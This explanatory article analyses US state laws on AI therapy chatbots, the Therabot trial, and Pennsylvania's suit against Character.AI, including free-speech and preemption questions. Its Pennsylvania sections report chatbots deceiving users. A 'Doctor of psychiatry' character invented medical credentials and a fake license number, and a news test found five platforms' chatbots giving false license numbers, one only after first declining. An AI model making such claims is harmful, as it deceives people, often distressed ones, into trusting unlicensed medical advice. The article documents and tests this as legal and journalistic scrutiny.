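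The case for these laws also includes professional interests. In announcing its law, Illinois listed protecting the jobs of behavioral health providers among the benefits. Nevada's association of social workers, NASW-NV, campaigned for AB 406. Its *AI regulation in Nevada* cites risks to public safety and to "the integrity of licensed professionals". A profession that gains from a ban on its competitors may still be right about the danger, but its interest is a reason to ask for evidence from outside the profession.

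Critics reply that the alternative to a chatbot is often no therapist. *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear*, a commentary from the libertarian Reason Foundation, argues that AB 406 could "prematurely deny residents access" to safe and effective treatment. Kuhn acknowledged that some people use the apps because they can't find or afford a therapist, or because theirs is asleep when a crisis comes, but said they would be better served by calling 988, the national crisis line. Calling 988 makes sense for a crisis in the middle of the night, but it does not replace weekly treatment for someone who has been on a waiting list for months.

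The bans are also easier to enforce against some products than others. An app for depression built with clinicians' help has an obvious therapeutic purpose, while a companion chatbot that comforts the same person every night has no stated one. In Nevada, the chatbot may also not meet the law's test of being "specifically programmed" to provide care. Users could move from the specialized product to the general one, which may have fewer safeguards, though how often this happens is unknown.

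### What the Therabot trial showed

The best-known evidence that a chatbot can help comes from the Therabot trial, which the California Assembly committee cited. Heinz and colleagues published it in *NEJM AI* in March 2025. They studied 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, randomly assigning 106 to use Therabot for four weeks and 104 to a waiting list. Among Therabot users, depression symptoms fell by an average of 51%, anxiety symptoms by 31%, and concerns about weight and body image by 19%. These improvements were larger than those in the waiting-list group.

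Random assignment makes it likely that access to the program caused the difference. But people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, so the trial can't separate the effect of what Therabot said from the effects of attention and the expectation of getting better. The trial also didn't compare Therabot with a human therapist, so it would not meet the standard in Utah's safety policy, which concerns risk relative to human therapy.

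Therabot also differed from a companion chatbot in ways that matter for the laws. Its makers trained it on therapeutic conversations written for the purpose. During the trial, staff read the chatbot's messages after it sent them, and stepped in when a participant seemed to be at risk or Therabot had given inappropriate advice. The result supports supervised use of a specialized chatbot over a few weeks. It provides very little evidence about a Character.AI therapist that a stranger created from a short description and nobody supervises, particularly when the user is a teenager or in crisis.

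The trial is still a problem for a blanket ban. Neither Illinois nor Nevada made an exception for research, although a study with recruited participants might not count as offering therapy "to the public" under Illinois law. Later laws in Maine, Vermont and Colorado exempt supervised research, so scientists there can test whether the restrictions are still needed.

### The 2026 laws, and which of them are bans

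State legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, and 29 became law in 20 states, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026). Few of these laws deal specifically with therapy. In *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, Ruder (2026) adds Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont to Illinois and Nevada, but only some of those five additions ban such chatbots.

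| State | Main rule for companies | In effect |
|---|---|---|
| Maine | May not offer therapy unless a licensed professional provides it | July 29, 2026 |
| Vermont | May not offer mental health services unless a mental health professional provides them | June 17, 2026 |
| Rhode Island | May not offer therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it | June 22, 2026 or January 1, 2027 (sources differ) |
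| Tennessee | May not present AI as a qualified mental health professional | July 1, 2026 |
| Colorado | May not say that AI provides psychotherapy or imply that it equals a licensed therapist | August 12, 2026 |

Maine's law is similar to Illinois's. It prohibits anyone from offering therapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional provides it, according to the Maine Hospital Association's *Legislative Wrap Up* (2026). Kuhn told the committee that this part of the bill targeted therapy apps such as Ash, which is advertised as "an AI built for mental health and emotional support".

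Vermont's ban defines professionals more broadly. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) includes peer support providers and some unlicensed psychotherapists. Professionals may use AI tools that meet federal privacy rules if they review and approve the services. They may also prescribe or recommend software that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared.

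VTDigger's *What's AI's place in mental health care* (2026) quotes a legislator as saying that the main aim was "to prohibit independent AI therapy bots". The text may not do this, because it defines mental health services as those provided through therapeutic communications "and therapeutic decisions", and a therapeutic decision is a final clinical determination about diagnosis or treatment. A company could argue that its chatbot only talks with people and never makes such a determination.

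The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) also appears to be one of the bans. Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) describes a rule like the one in Illinois and says it takes effect in January 2027. Orrick's *Rhode Island*, an entry in the law firm's tracker of AI laws, gives a June date instead. The act also requires professionals to get a patient's informed consent before AI assists in therapy sessions and to make the treatment decisions themselves.

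Tennessee's law, which is less than a page long, forbids developers and deployers to advertise or represent that an AI system "is or is able to act as" a qualified mental health professional, as LexBlog (2026) reports. It does not ban AI therapy, so a chatbot that gives advice without making such a claim does not violate it. The law is closer to AB 489 than to Illinois's law, except that it lets private parties sue.

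As introduced, Colorado's *House Bill 26-1195* would have made it unlawful to offer psychotherapy unless a regulated professional provided it, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary. Legislators dropped that ban before the governor signed the bill on June 3. The signed act limits what professionals may do with AI, and a chatbot may join a therapeutic conversation only while the professional is taking part in real time.

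Colorado regulates the claims companies make about AI systems. A system's advertising, interface and output may not imply that a licensed therapist provides or endorses what it says, or that users' data is protected in a way comparable to a therapist's duty of confidentiality. The confidentiality rule addresses one of the Consumer Federation's main complaints about Meta and Character.AI. Self-help and coaching tools are exempt if they do not diagnose or treat disorders and clearly say that they do not replace clinical care. The CBT app would probably be exempt, even if a therapist assigned it as homework. The Colorado House Democrats nevertheless said that the law makes sure psychotherapy is "human-delivered by a licensed professional", which is closer to their original bill than to the final law.

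States are also restricting what chatbots can claim through laws on companion chatbots. Twelve states have passed such laws, which commonly ban misrepresenting licensed services, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Nebraska's law requires a chatbot to disclose that it is AI and prohibits the service from presenting itself as designed to provide professional mental health care, according to Hooper Lundy's *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health*.

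California nearly joined the states with bans. State Senator Steve Padilla's SB 903 would have let AI support clinicians but not practice psychotherapy, according to Ibarra's *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice* (2026). Governor Newsom, who had signed AB 489 a year earlier, vetoed the bill, according to The Professions Cloud's *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (2026).

No state appears to have announced a penalty under any of these AI therapy laws by early December 2026, when most of the 2026 laws had been in force for only a few months. In Vermont and Tennessee, a user may well bring the first case, since users as well as officials can enforce the laws there.

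## Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI and the legal defenses

On May 1, 2026, Pennsylvania's Department of State and State Board of Medicine sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, under the state's Medical Practice Act rather than a new law on AI.

### The investigator and "Emilie"

Since February, a task force at the Pennsylvania Department of State had been looking for chatbots that posed as licensed professionals. According to the department's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), investigator William King opened a free Character.AI account in Harrisburg with his government email address. He searched for "psychiatry", found many characters and chose "Emilie", whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." By mid-April the character had about 45,500 user interactions.

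King told the character that he felt sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. It brought up depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When King asked if it could do the assessment itself, to see whether medication might help, it replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor." It claimed to have attended medical school at Imperial College London, practiced for seven years and registered with Britain's General Medical Council. King then asked about Pennsylvania. The character said it was licensed there too and had worked in Philadelphia for a while, and it gave its license number as PS306189, which is not a valid Pennsylvania medical license number.

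Reporters and consumer groups had gotten similar answers in 2025, but this tester worked for a state that can enforce a licensing law, and he vouched for his account under penalty of law.

### What the state has to prove

The Medical Practice Act forbids anyone but a medical doctor to practice medicine or purport to practice it. It also forbids anyone else to "hold forth as authorized" to practice, whether by using a title such as "physician" or in some other way. The act therefore combines title protection with a ban on unlicensed practice, and the state could win by proving that the chatbot falsely claimed to have a license, without proving that a chat amounts to medical care.

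The state also doesn't have to show that anyone was injured. The families in Florida and Texas had to connect a chatbot's words to harm to a child, whereas King's single conversation may be enough in Pennsylvania. If the court finds a violation, the act requires it to issue an injunction.

In its petition, Pennsylvania asks the court to order the company to stop practicing medicine unlawfully, but does not ask for money. The Shapiro Administration called the suit the first of its kind announced by a governor and said it was also seeking a preliminary injunction, which would apply while the case continues. Either order might not cover many of the characters, such as those posing as psychologists or nurses, because the suit concerns the practice of medicine.

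The company had 30 days after receiving the petition to respond. No answer or ruling appears to have become public by early December 2026.

### Spotlight PA's test of other platforms

In June 2026 the news organization Spotlight PA checked whether other chatbots behaved like Emilie. According to White's *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, a reporter used online articles and message boards to find ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots. The reporter picked a ready-made character or, where necessary, wrote a description to create a doctor, then listed hypothetical symptoms and asked for a diagnosis.

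Chatbots on five platforms (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) gave false Pennsylvania medical license numbers when prompted. "Dr. Jenna", a ready-made Talkie character with more than 37,000 "connectors", suggested depression as a possible cause of the symptoms described to it and gave its license number as 12345. Under the same circumstances, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed.

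The test shows that the problem extends beyond Character.AI, but not how often ordinary users encounter it. Ten platforms chosen for their popularity are a small sample, and White does not report how many times the reporter tried each one. Some of the five results are also weaker evidence than others. The Replika chatbot first said it couldn't give medical advice and recommended a health care provider. It gave a license number only after the reporter told the chatbot it was a doctor. A user who has just assigned a chatbot that role is unlikely to be fooled by the license number, but someone who finds Dr. Jenna while browsing might be.

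### Fiction and disclaimers

In a public reply quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice*, Character.AI said that its characters are fictional and that every chat has a disclaimer. It had given the same reply to earlier complaints.

This defense has some force. "You are her patient" reads like the opening of a scene, and King had created a character of his own to use in his chats. An actor who plays a doctor doesn't need a medical license. But King went beyond the scene when he asked about a license in his home state, and the character gave him a number that the state could check against its records. A company that offers fictional doctors could have them step out of the role when a user asks about a license.

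The parts of the Medical Practice Act that the state relies on contain no exception for disclaimers, but a judge could consider disclaimers when deciding whether the company held a character out as a doctor. Jennifer Kraschnewski, a physician at Penn State, told White that she wasn't convinced disclaimers get through to users, who often ask AI about symptoms much as they would search Google. Her doubt is only a clinician's impression, but it is plausible because the character's answers contradict the notice.

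In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida considered a related claim under Florida's consumer protection law. Judge Anne Conway found that Megan Garcia had adequately alleged deception, citing characters that insisted they were real people and others that posed as mental health professionals. But Conway noted that Garcia never specifically alleged that her son believed the therapists had licenses. The claim survived because he allegedly believed the characters were real. Pennsylvania avoids this difficulty because its act doesn't require anyone to have been injured or, probably, deceived.

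### User-created characters and Section 230

The law firm Dechert describes Emilie as user-created, though the state's petition does not identify its creator. If a user created it, they presumably wrote "Doctor of psychiatry" in the description but not the license number. The number is therefore better evidence against the company than the title is, as in the Consumer Federation's North Carolina test.

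In Florida, Conway took as true Garcia's allegation that custom characters rely mainly on the company's programming and training data. Pennsylvania also has to connect the character's claim to the company. In its petition, the state accuses Character Technologies of "allowing" a character to hold itself out as a doctor, but the provisions it quotes don't specify whether allowing this is a violation. AB 489 addresses this by naming developers and deployers.

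Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from liability for what their users post, could give Character.AI a similar defense. But the law does not cover information that the service itself helped to create, so the company's defense would be weaker than that of a forum where a human user posts a fake medical license.

Kindroid told Spotlight PA that its model makes up a license number to match the character's role. This supports the claim that Kindroid didn't intend to deceive anyone, but makes it harder to argue that the number came from a user.

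A platform might respond that its model only continues what users have started. That argument is stronger when the user has written "licensed in Pennsylvania" into the description or told the chatbot to be a doctor, as the reporter did on Replika. The *Garcia* order does not mention Section 230, so it doesn't help either side on this point.

### Whether software can practice medicine

AP's *Pa. sues AI company over medical chatbots* (2026) suggests that the case could raise the question of whether AI can practice medicine or only repeats material from the internet. Parts of the Medical Practice Act assume that the offender is human. The Act directs the court to stop "him" from practicing until he has a license, which neither a company nor a chatbot can get because neither can attend medical school.

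Pennsylvania can reply that it sued the company rather than the chatbot, and that the law often treats companies as persons. It can also win by showing that the chatbot falsely claimed to be licensed, without proving that the chatbot actually practiced the profession.

If the court does reach the question of practice, the lack of any physical treatment won't settle it. In August 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on telehealth licensing in *MacDonald v. President of the New Jersey State Board of Medical Examiners*. Judge Hardiman's opinion (2026) cites several cases in which courts treated advice alone as medical practice. In 1907, a New York court upheld the conviction of someone who gave no drugs but claimed to diagnose a disease and prescribed changes in diet and conduct. In a later New Jersey case, a food-store owner practiced medicine unlawfully by diagnosing people's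 ailments.

Hardiman also distinguishes advice to an individual patient from general discussion of medicine, which needs no license. This distinction helps answer the point about internet material, because an article on depression is written for a general audience, while Emilie responded to symptoms King had described. Still, the evidence that Emilie actually practiced medicine is thin. In the exchanges the petition reports, Emilie mentioned depression and offered an assessment but did not diagnose King or recommend a drug.

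When a chatbot claims no license, it is harder for plaintiffs to avoid the question of whether it practiced medicine. Sam Nelson's parents, in *Turner-Scott v. OpenAI*, and eight states, in suits filed in October 2026, challenge medical advice from a general chatbot. Without a false credential to point to, they have to show that the advice itself was unlawful or negligent.

### Three rulings on free speech

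Character Technologies argued in Florida that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims because its chatbots' output was speech that users had a right to receive. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights. But she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage", and let most of the claims continue.

This is narrower than a ruling that chatbot output has no constitutional protection. Conway's main objection was that the defendants compared their chatbots to video game characters and social media without explaining why a language model's words express anything. She drew on an opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human makes an expressive choice when a company leaves decisions to an AI tool. The company could have offered a better explanation later in the case, but it agreed to settle.

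Free-speech advocates thought the order was wrong or at least too hasty. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary from the free-speech group FIRE, calls the analysis "cursory". *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also objects to Conway's doubts. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, highlights the words "at this stage" and adds that the company's role is unclear if it doesn't claim to be the publisher. The critics have a point about users, whose interest in reading a text doesn't obviously depend on whether a human wrote it. The ruling came from a federal trial judge in Florida, so it does not bind a Pennsylvania court.

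The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) concerned a human speaker, Kaley Chiles, a licensed counselor who offered only talk therapy. She challenged Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors (therapy that tries to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity). The Court ruled 8–1 in March that her therapy was speech, and that calling it "treatment" did not turn it into conduct. It also found that Colorado had discriminated by viewpoint, because the law let counselors support a client's identity but not help change it. The Court sent the case back for stricter review.

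*Chiles* does not make licensing laws unconstitutional. The Court distinguished Colorado's ban from traditional licensing laws, which set the qualifications for a profession without dictating what its members may think. In a separate opinion, Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a health care law regulating the content of speech without favoring a viewpoint would raise a "different and more difficult question".

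The Third Circuit considered a law of that kind five months later. A cancer specialist in Massachusetts and a neurosurgeon in Pittsburgh wanted to advise patients in New Jersey by video without New Jersey licenses. Judge Hardiman agreed with them that medical advice is speech and that the license requirement depends on the content of that speech. Laws that regulate speech based on its content normally face strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule, and few survive it.

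The Third Circuit upheld New Jersey's medical licensing requirement under intermediate scrutiny rather than strict scrutiny because of the history of medical licensing. Intermediate scrutiny requires a law to serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Henry VIII gave London's physicians a licensing charter in 1518, and New York and New Jersey passed licensing laws before the Revolution. States rarely enforced their early laws and repealed most of them in the Jacksonian era, but every state had a medical licensing law by 1898.

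This ruling helps Pennsylvania more than *Garcia* does. Pennsylvania is in the Third Circuit, although the state's own courts don't have to follow that court on constitutional questions. Emilie also posed as a physician, and Hardiman traces the history of licensing in that profession. If the state may require a real doctor to hold a license before giving advice, it can surely stop a company from presenting a chatbot as a doctor.

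### False credentials and AI therapy

A ban on false credentials restricts very little speech. Under such a ban, Emilie could still discuss sadness, sleep and medication, and give any opinion about them, as long as the chatbot didn't claim a license. A state can also check its own records to see whether a license exists.

Even so, false statements do not automatically lose constitutional protection. *Chiles* lists fraud among the traditional exceptions, but it also cites the Court's refusal to create a general exception for lies in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). That case involved a man who falsely claimed to have a military medal. A false claim to a medical license is closer to fraud than his lie was, because a patient may rely on it when deciding whether to see a doctor or take a drug. Character.AI also sells subscriptions, although its basic service is free. The company's best objection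 would be that some users want a convincing doctor in a story. That might lead a court to limit an injunction to claims that a user could reasonably take as real, while still letting the state act against those claims.

Illinois's ban on AI therapy restricts much more, because it can stop a chatbot from giving accurate, helpful advice to an adult who knows it is software. After *Chiles*, the state can't avoid free-speech review simply by calling the conversation "treatment", at least if courts accept that the chatbot's output is speech.

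The state would reply that its law concerns qualifications and favors no viewpoint. It could cite Hardiman and *Brokamp v. James*, in which another federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, treated a licensing law for mental health counselors as content-neutral. But the long history used to uphold medical licensing is less help with counseling, because the first state law licensing counselors apparently dates only from 1976, according to the U.S. Supreme Court.

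The burden is also different because a chatbot can't get a license at all. The doctors in the New Jersey case could get licenses by filling out forms and paying fees, which they put at $550, and the court considered that burden slight. Under intermediate scrutiny, a company could point to Utah, which allows mental health chatbots under conditions, as evidence that Illinois could protect people with a less restrictive law.

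Illinois would then need evidence that lighter rules aren't enough. In a May 2026 study that Kraschnewski co-wrote, physicians judged common language models' diagnoses accurate about 76% of the time. She told White that the error rate was more than double that of an average physician. The study supports caution about medical advice, but it concerns diagnosis rather than therapy. A state defending a ban on false claims to hold a license wouldn't need such evidence, because good advice wouldn't make the claim true.

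### Federal efforts to override state AI laws

In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also called for a national law that would override many of them, to be proposed to Congress. An executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself, and Congress does not appear to have passed such a law as of early December 2026. AB 489, the Illinois and Nevada bans and Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act therefore remain in force.

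The task force could still sue over the laws written specifically for AI. It could argue, as the order suggests, that they unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce. The doctors in the Third Circuit case made a similar argument against New Jersey's license requirement and lost, because the requirement treated in-state and out-of-state doctors alike and its burdens were not clearly excessive. States could use the same reasoning to defend laws against false credentials, since those laws apply to companies wherever they are headquartered.

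The Medical Practice Act is the hardest of these laws for the federal government to override as AI regulation, because it applies to people who falsely claim medical credentials as well as to chatbots. A federal law aimed at state AI rules could preempt AB 489 or the Illinois ban without blocking Pennsylvania's suit, unless Congress also exempted AI companies from ordinary licensing laws.
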